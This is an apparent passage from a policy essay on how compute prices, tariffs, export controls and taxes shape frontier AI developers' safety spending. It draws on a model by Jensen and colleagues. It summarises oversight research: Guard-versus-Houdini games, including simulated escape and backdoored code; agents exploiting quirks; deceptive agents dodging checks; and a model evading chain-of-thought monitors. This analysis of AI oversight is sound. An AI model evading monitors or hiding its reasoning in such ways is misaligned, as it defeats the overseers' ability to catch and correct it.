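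The objection weakens the condition θ > α/β less than it first seems to. The condition applies when both uses of compute change in proportion, whatever the developer's motives. If developers cut safety first when money is tight, a price rise improves safety only if it makes systems much easier to keep safe, which requires a larger θ. If outside pressure protects their safety work, a smaller θ is enough.

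### How far compute buys safety research

In 2023 Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on how safety scales with compute. They cited Anthropic research that found power laws on some safety benchmarks, and noted that models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful. These results were a reason to think cheaper compute might be safe, but they came from chatbots far weaker than those of 2026.

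More recent experiments have tested whether compute can replace safety researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

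Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But when the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspected that its way of drawing out the model's judgements was the cause, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

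*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing their results. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

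The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had one attempt while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150.

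These experiments weaken the argument that expensive chips favour safety work because it relies on people. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while Wen and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour. If compute prices rose 20 percent and the agents' entire cost rose with them, an agent would cost $26.40 an hour, still less than a fifth of the human rate. Safety teams would therefore keep moving work to agents, and their budgets would increasingly depend on the price of compute.

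Neither experiment estimates α. To do that, researchers would have to run the same programme with, say, one, ten and a hundred times the compute and measure how much safer the resulting models were. They would have to do the same for capability research, because developers can use agents for that too. If agents speed up both kinds of research equally, α/β does not change.

Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect safety research to fall behind capability research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour on one chip. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and safety researchers would need many such runs to test a fix. Capability researchers usually get results sooner, so they would make more progress with the same compute.

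Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that capability and alignment research differ in how easily results can be checked, as well as in speed. A capability researcher can usually tell from a benchmark whether a change worked. An alignment researcher has to infer from indirect evidence whether a powerful system would behave badly in a situation too dangerous to test. People judge such evidence poorly, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. Because the agents share the same training, their errors may also be similar, so a hundred studies could all be wrong in the same way.

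If that is right, more compute could make systems look safer without making them safer, and any α that researchers measured would be too high. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also expect the problem to grow, because more capable agents produce work that is harder to check and can misbehave in more ways. In the model, this corresponds to a positive θ. They offer an argument and no measurements, but the two experiments can't refute it because both used problems that a computer could score.

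Some safety costs may also grow more slowly than the model implies. If a developer can pick out the riskiest 0.1 percent of its agents' actions and uses 100 times the usual compute to check them, the total bill rises by about 10 percent. The saving depends on recognising dangerous actions in advance, which a deceptive agent would try to prevent.

### Whether stronger overseers keep up with stronger models

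A developer can use AI models to watch other AI models, so progress in AI improves both the overseer and the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured which side gains more. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They compared each model's skill at the game with its general ability, using Elo ratings, the chess rating system. A player rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of winning.

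In Debate, a judge acting as the Guard decides which of two arguing models is right. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, both sides improved, but the Guards improved faster. In Wargames, a simulated escape from an AI company, only the Guards improved. In Backdoor Code, however, models gained more skill at planting hidden flaws in a program than at finding them. The stronger attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but were no better at hiding it.

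Results from three of the four games therefore suggest that oversight could become easier if both sides improved together, which would be an argument for cheaper compute. But oversight could still fail often. The team estimated its success rate against a system 400 points stronger than the starting Guard, if Guards could supervise in several smaller steps. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. If a price change improved those odds only slightly, most of the danger would remain.

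The games can't show whether higher compute prices would increase or reduce safety at frontier developers. They measure ability rather than compute, use models from 2025 or earlier, and instruct the Houdini to misbehave. A developer also decides how much compute its overseers get, but in the games a Guard's strength depends only on which model plays it.

### Whether more capable models are harder to keep safe

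Several studies from 2026 compare models of different sizes, which is the nearest thing to direct evidence on θ. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests 13 models after further training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The behaviour of larger models tended to worsen more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and harm. This pattern came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models barely changed, and one with 20 billion parameters behaved slightly better than before.

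*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) covers a different kind of training, in which a model learns repeatedly from its own answers. Across six versions of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance with harmful requests increased more in larger models. The study's explanation is that larger models respond more strongly to cues in the text they are given, so each round of training has a stronger response to learn from.

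Both findings suggest θ is above zero, but neither comes close to showing that it is above α/β. They measure how badly a model turns out after a particular kind of training, not how much compute a developer would need to prevent or repair the damage. If a few hours of extra training fixed a large model as easily as a small one, the damage would matter little to the choice between cheap and expensive compute.

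Other results suggest that θ changes with model size. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares models' scores on a reasoning test and a truthfulness test. Across eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, those that reasoned better were less truthful (a correlation of −0.989). Among models above 7 billion parameters from other families, the two scores rose together, with a correlation above 0.78. If safety followed the same pattern, expensive compute might improve it while models were small and harm it once they were large. But the two groups overlap in size and come from different developers, so the reversal may be due as much to how the models were built as to their size. A truthfulness test is also a poor measure of the probability of disaster.

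Using a larger model does not always improve monitoring. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests six ways of detecting unfamiliar failures with Google's Gemma 2 models. On average, the methods caught more failures with the 9-billion-parameter model than with the 2-billion one, but the number fell with the 27-billion one. The drop may have occurred only because the training settings did not suit the largest model.

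*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by estimating, for each risk, an exponent that shows how fast the burden of keeping a model safe grows with its capability. Scaling helps if the exponent is below 1, because capability then grows faster than the burden, but unsolved problems accumulate if it is above 1. The exponent plays almost the same role as θβ/α, which also has its turning point at 1.

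A toy model in the same work shows how such measurements could mislead. The baseline exponent is 1, and the fastest-growing of the risks that developers correct has an exponent of 1.15, but an analyst using only the model sizes available so far gets 0.91. That analyst would conclude that scaling helps and, in the terms of Jensen and colleagues, that cheaper compute improves safety, but the opposite is true for the worst of those risks. The numbers are illustrative, but frontier developers have the same problem because they need to know about models larger than any they have built.

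OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does. OpenAI found it less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could do this, compared with earlier models. OpenAI said Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though largely in tests that instructed it to try.

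This evidence doesn't show whether higher compute prices help or harm safety overall, because no study estimates α, β and θ together for a frontier model. The answer probably differs between risks. Expensive compute would probably do more harm than good for failures that a benchmark can catch, because agents can find fixes cheaply and the fixes carry over to somewhat larger models. Slowing every developer down looks more useful for failures that a capable model could hide, where the arguments of Bowkis and colleagues and the decline in Astra's monitorability support a higher θ. A disaster is more likely to come from these hidden failures, so they should count for more, even though the evidence about them is weaker.

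A higher compute price could also change θ itself, which Jensen and colleagues treat as fixed. When chips are expensive, developers have more reason to adopt designs that need fewer of them, and some of those designs may be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient design called a looped Transformer. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a compute tax high enough to slow developers down could also encourage them to build models that are harder to check.

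## Which compute policies reach developers, and whom they favour

A government can tax chips or restrict who can buy them, but it rarely sets the price that developers pay for compute. Sellers may absorb part of a tax, and a policy may raise costs for some developers but not for their rivals.

### Who pays a tax on compute

Suppose a fixed number of chips is available to rent, and developers want exactly that number at $3 an hour. A government then charges renters a levy of 20 percent of the rent. If the chips' owners kept the rent at $3, developers would pay $3.60 and rent fewer chips, leaving some idle. Owners would therefore cut the rent to $2.50, where every chip is in use again. Developers would then pay $2.50 in rent and 50 cents in levy, the same $3 as before. The owners bear the whole levy, and developers have no reason to change how much safety work they do.

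Economists call the part of a tax that reaches the buyer's price the pass-through. In this example it is zero, but it rises over time because owners who earn less order fewer new chips. Suppose that owners offer about 1 percent fewer chips for each 1 percent fall in the rent they receive, and that developers rent about half a percent fewer hours for each 1 percent rise in what they pay. The same levy then leaves developers paying about $3.39 and owners receiving $2.82, and developers rent 6 percent fewer hours. For a small tax, the rule is:

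pass-through ≈ supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity, ignoring its minus sign)

With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, developers bear about two-thirds of the levy. If owners could always earn $3 elsewhere, they would accept nothing less, so developers would bear the whole levy and pay $3.60.

Supply looked tight in late 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies expected new export rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no loss of revenue because the company had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. If she is right, a worldwide tax on compute would at first fall mainly on Nvidia and the owners of existing chips.

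If the United States alone put a tariff on chips, a chip maker with a backlog could sell to data centres elsewhere, so American data-centre owners would have to pay nearly the whole tariff to keep getting chips. But developers can rent chips abroad over the internet, so American rents couldn't rise far above those in other countries. Over time, the tariff might do more to move data centres out of the United States than to raise developers' costs.

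### How contracts delay the effect

Developers rent much of their compute under contracts that last for years. Anthropic must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report on its draft prospectus, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi. It owes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the $450 billion figure may leave out some deals.

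Even $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, about 2.5 to 3.6 times Anthropic's annualized compute cost in the first half of 2026, so the company has already contracted for a lot of growth. If the contracts fix the price of each chip-hour, the cloud companies would bear the cost of a new tariff on this compute until the contracts expire. If Anthropic has only promised to spend a certain sum, its suppliers could raise their rates, and the same money would buy fewer hours.

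Contracts also weaken the effect of market prices on how a company uses the compute it has already committed to buy. Anthropic pays the same for an hour of that compute whether safety researchers, capability researchers or nobody uses it. A higher market price would discourage the company from renting more chips, but it wouldn't make safety work on the existing ones more expensive.

The income effect may also be slow. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. If compute prices had been 20 percent higher over the previous six months, it would have spent about $1.8 billion more. A company in that position could cover the increase from its reserves, though it might still choose to cut safety work.

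### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the controls by allowing officials to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The rule capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers, and required sellers to show that the exports would not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

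Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, so both Beijing and Washington were limiting the supply.

A second rule, in force since 19 November, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. That is roughly 700 to 860 H200-class chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *US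 Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

Chinese developers bear most of the burden. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

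American developers may gain a little. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. And if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips Chinese companies would have used go to other customers, including American developers.

### Tariffs

Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research and development, and startups, among other uses (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026), so the tariff barely affects frontier developers. In the first half of 2026, processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost untaxed (Hsiao, *Exemption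 that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, 2026).

The tariff exemptions favour some buyers over others. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026), a data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and a startup only if its annual revenue is below $1 billion. A smaller data centre run by an established company might have to pay the tariff unless another exemption applies, such as the one for research. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China because American rules require them to pass through the United States for testing, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips*.

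A broader tariff could still reach American developers. Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the Commerce Department's review of the data-centre market, due on 1 July, was still unpublished in late August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not have to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The broader rate was still unannounced on 26 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. A separate set of tariffs, proposed on 25 November, exempts chips and servers except for an additional duty of up to 10 percent on technology from China. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* gives 11 March 2027 as the deadline for a final decision on that duty.

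The largest cost estimate comes from a technology industry lobby group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers, without the exemption, would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on building data centres and put about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031 at risk. Compute rents would probably rise by less than 15.6 percent, because they also cover electricity and other running costs.

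CCIA has an interest in a high estimate. It also describes data-centre equipment as scarce, and in a shortage sellers would normally absorb part of a tax. Its estimate is therefore more plausible if chip makers can easily sell to other countries instead. Even a 15.6 percent increase would barely change the risk of disaster in Jensen and colleagues' model.

### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity prices probably matter less to developers than whether they can get a power connection, because a data centre can't run without one. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the chip rents for $3 an hour. The electricity then costs 12 cents an hour, or 4 percent of the rent, so doubling electricity prices would raise the full cost of an hour by only 4 percent.

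PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and is about 6.8 gigawatts short of supply, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. On 16 November it proposed shortening the study that precedes a large new connection from two years to one. The plan would also help states and utilities bill data centres directly for the grid upgrades they need, instead of spreading the cost over all customers. PJM expects to open the first round of faster studies in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The plan therefore won't help developers much before 2028.

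Other limits are unsettled. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The regulator considered that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott called in August for an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection, and the grid operator delayed its reviews. The queue held requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), although developers may never build many of those projects.

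Six regional grid operators, including PJM, have proposed rules on deposits, upgrade costs and power cuts for large users. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the proposals differ by region, especially on cost and on whether a project must bring its own power supply.

Connection limits favour companies that already have powered data centres. When nobody can add capacity, owners can charge more for what they have. Developers that rent must pay the higher price when they need more compute, while those with their own sites, such as Google, avoid it. The levy in the first example had the opposite effect, because owners paid it and developers' costs stayed the same.

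### What the model predicts when prices differ

Several of these policies change the price of compute for one group of developers relative to another. Jensen and colleagues studied this case by lowering the compute price for one of two competing developers and leaving the other's unchanged.

A large enough compute discount for one developer pushes the risk of disaster towards zero, provided that developers lose more than the prize in a disaster. The other developer can no longer compete, so the favoured one doesn't need to put everything into performance and can buy a lot of safety with its cheap compute.

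When any developer can cause a disaster, the equations imply that this result also requires some trade-off between safety and performance (θ above zero). With that trade-off, the losing developer becomes safer as it gives up on performance. Without it (θ = 0), the developer's safety depends only on its safety spending, for which it pays full price. It won't spend more than it stands to gain or lose, so some risk remains however cheap its rival's compute becomes.

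A small discount can raise the risk instead. In the earlier example with θ = 1.5, each developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and the chance that both avoid it is 64 percent. If one developer pays half price and doubles both its safety and its performance compute, its own chance falls to 77 percent and the joint chance to about 62 percent. These figures assume that neither developer adjusts its budget, but Jensen and colleagues also found that safety first fell as one developer's price came down, unless θ was low.

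Safety also depends on which developer gets the discount. Suppose that one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and that the government can halve the price of compute for either. When the trade-off is strong, aiding the more productive developer is safer, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on it to cut corners. Aiding the weaker developer would narrow the gap and make both race harder. But when the trade-off is very strong, giving no discount is safest.

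The advice can reverse when the trade-off is weak. Both developers are then willing to pay for safety, and a wider gap between them mainly pushes the weaker one to cut back on it. In the version where any developer can cause a disaster, aiding the weaker developer is better. If only the winner can cause one, aiding the more productive developer is better unless performance strongly improves safety (θ below −1).

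### Why aid to the more careful developer can backfire

Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. In their example, one developer judges the difficulty correctly and the other underestimates it. If the second developer is only slightly too optimistic, helping it can be safer than helping the first. If it believes safety is trivially easy, helping the first is always safer, but only in the version where the loser can't cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one, a careless developer remains dangerous even after falling behind.

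The appendix instead defines the more worried developer as the one that expects to lose more in a disaster. In one example, that developer expects to lose twice as much as its rival, and any developer can cause a disaster. Making compute cheaper for the less worried developer then gives a safer result than making it cheaper for the more worried one, at every value of θ in the example.

This happens because the two developers respond differently to falling behind. If the more worried developer gets cheaper compute, its rival neglects safety to catch up, and the worried developer may not be able to make up for the added risk. If the less worried developer gets the cheaper compute, its lead means it can spend more on safety. The worried developer falls behind but sacrifices less safety to compete, because it fears a disaster more.

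The result depends on the model's assumptions. When Jensen and colleagues made safety compute ten times as productive and performance compute half as productive, aiding the more worried developer was better at high values of θ. Both developers in the model also value safety only because a disaster would harm them, and a developer that cared about safety for its own sake might use a discount differently.

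A government would therefore need to know which company takes safety most seriously, how that company's rivals would respond, and whether a rival that lost the race could still cause a disaster. Otherwise, it has little basis for expecting a moderate discount for that company to reduce risk.

### Two real cases of unequal prices

Export controls resemble a discount for American developers, but they work by raising Chinese developers' costs. Jensen and colleagues simulated only discounts, so their results apply only loosely to export controls. If American developers are more productive and the trade-off between safety and performance is strong, a wider lead over China could make them feel more secure about slowing down. If the trade-off is weak, the controls might instead push Chinese developers to cut corners.

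The first effect is probably small because American developers also compete with one another. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, interprets the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants the rest of the industry to slow down too. Handicapping Chinese companies doesn't solve that problem. Chinese companies also appear to be getting around the controls. The Indian Express reported that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on banned Blackwell chips. Chinese developers are therefore still competing, and the controls fall well short of creating the very large advantage that drives risk towards zero in the model.

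The other case is cloud companies that both supply developers and own part of them. Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of different customers getting different prices for compute. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google also trains competing models.

Part-ownership could make a race less intense even without a discount. Suppose Google and Anthropic are the only two developers and Google owns 10 percent of Anthropic. Google would get a tenth of the prize even if Anthropic won, so winning would add only the other 90 percent. Google would also have more to lose from a disaster that destroyed the prize for both. Both changes give Google a reason to favour safety over speed, but the effect is modest while the stake is small.

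Cheap compute from cloud partners is less promising. If every leading developer gets a discount from a partner, none gains an advantage, and the effect is the same as a lower price for all. When the trade-off is strong, that makes systems less safe. It is also unclear how much of a discount, if any, Anthropic gets in its large cloud contracts. Suppliers have limited power to demand more safety in return, because Anthropic buys from several of them and the shares that Google and Amazon are due to receive carry no vote on ordinary matters.

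### What a developer would do with a lead

The argument for favouring one developer depends on that developer using its lead to be careful. In the model it does, because the prize is fixed and a developer that is certain to win gains nothing more from improving its system. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result for very large subsidies no longer strictly holds if developers value better performance, or getting it sooner, for its own sake.

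Developers value more capable AI because customers pay more for better models, and a developer may also believe that powerful AI will cure diseases or give its country a military advantage. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer with that plan might well spend a compute discount on achieving it sooner. It could slow down once its rivals were far behind, but if the discount had no conditions, the government couldn't make it do so.

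A subsidy large enough to stop everyone else competing would also give one company control of a very powerful technology. The model omits that danger because it covers only disasters, not how the winner uses its power. A government that made one company dominant could depend on a few people's judgement. At Anthropic, for example, a single share that the founders control carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The government might also find it hard to withdraw its support if the country had come to rely on the company's systems.

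## Taxes on profits, research and compute

A profit tax applies to a company's income minus its costs. The US federal rate is 21 percent. How such a tax affects safety work depends mainly on which costs a developer can subtract and whether it has any profit to tax.

### Profit taxes and the cost of a disaster

Suppose a profitable developer pays a 21 percent tax on profits and can deduct every cost in the year it is paid. An extra $100 of spending then lowers its tax bill by $21 and costs it $79 after tax, whether the money buys a safety test or a capability experiment, so the tax doesn't change the relative cost of the two. The tax also takes 21 percent of any income the spending brings in, so a project that just broke even before the tax still breaks even after it. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* makes this point in defence of expensing, the immediate deduction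 of investment costs, which some critics see as a gift to data centres.

A disaster can upset the balance because a developer can't deduct everything it would lose. US law generally allows no deduction for fines, and nobody can deduct a ruined reputation or their own death. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer loses d in a disaster. If a profit tax at rate t applies to the prize and the compute bill but not to d, the payoff becomes:

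payoff = (1 − t)[σq − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)] − (1 − σ)d

Dividing everything by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is best, and it gives:

σq − (1 − σ) × d/(1 − t) − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

This is the original payoff with d/(1 − t) in place of d. The tax shrinks both the reward for winning and the cost of safety work, but not the loss, so at a 21 percent rate the loss weighs about 27 percent more in the developer's decisions (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). This is an extension of the model, and Jensen and colleagues did not report it.

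The tax has a small effect on safety. In an example with two identical developers and α, β and θ all at 0.5, each developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster without the tax, and would lose half the value of the prize if a disaster occurred. With the tax, each uses about 11 percent more compute for safety and 3 percent less for performance, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 81 percent.

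Even a 27 percent rise in the weight of d may be an overestimate, because taxes would reduce much of a developer's loss. The government would have taken part of any lost future profits, and companies can usually deduct compensation they pay to victims. If only half of d is untaxed, its weight rises by 13 percent. Bankruptcy has two opposite effects. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so no tax rate gives it a reason to prevent damage beyond that point. But a bankrupt company also has no profits from which to deduct the compensation it does pay, so more of that loss is untaxed.

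Few frontier developers pay much federal tax on profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay none because they make no profit, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are highly profitable, but the paper cites effective rates of only 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet. The average rate matters less for decisions about safety than the rate on the next dollar of profit, which can still be 21 percent for a company whose large deductions have lowered its average.

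### When a developer can deduct its costs

From 2022, US companies had to spread deductions for domestic research over five years. Public Law 119-21, the tax law of July 2025, restored the immediate deduction of the full cost, starting with the 2025 tax year. Companies must still spread the cost of research done abroad over fifteen years. The same law lets them deduct the full price of data-centre equipment immediately, a rule known as 100 percent bonus depreciation. AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* recommends that Congress end this rule.

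Waiting for a deduction makes it worth less. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the five-year rule raised the after-tax cost of $100 of research from $79 to about $82.60, or 4.5 percent. A company could deduct the cost of running monitors on a released model immediately, as an ordinary business expense. The five-year rule therefore made monitoring slightly cheaper relative to research, but it didn't favour capability research over safety research. The 2025 law removed the difference between monitoring and research for work done in the United States.

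Ending bonus depreciation for data centres would make chips more expensive relative to researchers. If companies had to deduct the price of chips over a typical five-year schedule, the after-tax cost of chips would rise by about 3 percent at the same interest rate, while the cost of researchers would not change. Safety projects that need few chips would gain a small relative advantage. Senator Mark Warner has proposed such a change for AI data centres. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

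### Which safety work counts as research

The US also gives companies a tax credit for research, which is subtracted from the tax bill itself, whereas a deduction lowers taxable profit. A developer's safety work can earn the credit only if it meets the legal definition of research. The company must be experimenting to resolve a technical uncertainty about a new or improved product or process. Routine quality-control testing and research done after commercial production has begun are excluded.

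The statute doesn't mention AI safety, but its wording suggests how different kinds of safety work would fare:

- Alignment research probably qualifies when it aims to make a particular model more reliable. Interpretability research with no product in view has a weaker claim.
- Tests for dangerous abilities probably qualify if researchers use the results to change the model. A standard set of checks just before release looks more like quality control.
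- Designing a new monitor may qualify. Running it all day on a released model probably doesn't, and neither does ordinary security.

A delay earns no credit at all, though the developer may still be able to claim for tests it runs in the meantime.

The credit covers researchers' wages, computers rented for research and usually 65 percent of what companies pay outside researchers, but not chips they own. A developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does, therefore gets more help with research that spends mostly on staff, which may favour safety research. A developer that rents its compute can also claim for large capability experiments.

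If a 10 percent tax credit covered capability research but not safety work, each dollar of capability research would cost the developer 90 cents. Safety work would then be about 11 percent more expensive relative to capability research (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). The credit would also leave the developer with more money, so the amount of safety work could still rise.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of $100 million and spends $6 million on safety and the rest on capability research. If each 1 percent rise in the relative price of safety work lowers the ratio of safety to capability work by half a percent, the credit increases safety work by about 5 percent and capability work by 11 percent. If each 1 percent rise lowers the ratio by 2 percent instead, safety work shrinks by almost 10 percent and capability work grows by 12 percent, so safety's share of the total work falls in both cases.

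The effective credit on an extra dollar of research is probably below 10 percent. Under one common method, the credit is 14 percent of a company's research spending above half its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar spent this year adds 14 cents to the credit now but raises that average later, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents in each of the next three years and leaves a net gain of about 7 cents.

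### Developers that make no profit

A developer without taxable profit gets nothing this year from an ordinary deduction or credit. It can carry both forward, but the tax saving is worth less if it comes years later, and it may never come. The tax system's bias towards work that counts as research therefore matters more at Google and Meta than at OpenAI or Anthropic today.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic is closer to paying tax. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was accounting charges that grew as the company's value rose, and such charges generally don't reduce taxable income. thezvi considers Anthropic profitable in its ordinary business. Once a company has taxable income, it can still use past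 losses to cancel up to 80 percent of it each year.

Subsidies that don't depend on profit could reach these developers sooner. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to work with Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid (The Business Times, *OpenAI asks US to expand chips tax credit to AI data centres*). Congress had raised the credit from 25 percent that July. Companies can take the existing credit as a cash payment, so a loss-making company could benefit at once.

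OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips. If all of that spending qualified, the credit would be worth $490 billion, but much of the spending might not qualify, and the payment would go to the data centres' owners. If buildings and equipment make up 70 percent of the cost of compute, and competition leads owners to pass on the whole saving to developers, compute would cost about 25 percent less. In the earlier examples from Jensen and colleagues' model, that would change a developer's 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster by only about one percentage point, lowering it at θ = 1.5 and raising it at θ = 0.5.

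### Would a tax cut buy more safety?

A developer might argue that lower taxes would let it spend more on safety. This is true only if the tax cut leaves it with more cash, a shortage of cash is what now limits its safety work, and it spends the extra cash on safety.

Anthropic's accounts give little support to the first step. A company that owes no tax on profits gains nothing today from a lower rate. A cut could still help indirectly if investors expected higher profits later and offered the company more money on better terms. But Anthropic has had no trouble raising money. According to thezvi, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

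A shortage of cash also seems unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety work. Its safety compute cost very roughly $0.8 billion a year at the rate estimated for the first half of 2026. Doubling that for a year would use about 0.6 percent of the company's cash and investments.

Anthropic has good reason to keep a reserve, because its cloud contracts, most of which it can't cancel, add up to more than three times its cash and investments. Its agreement with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times (2026). But the bills fall due over many years, and Anthropic expects customers to pay for much of the compute.

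Chips are a more likely constraint than cash. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, demand for the company's compute has historically exceeded capacity. When chips are scarce, a tax cut for the whole industry could just lead developers to bid more for the same chips. A safety team at Anthropic would still have to compete for compute with colleagues who serve customers or train new models.

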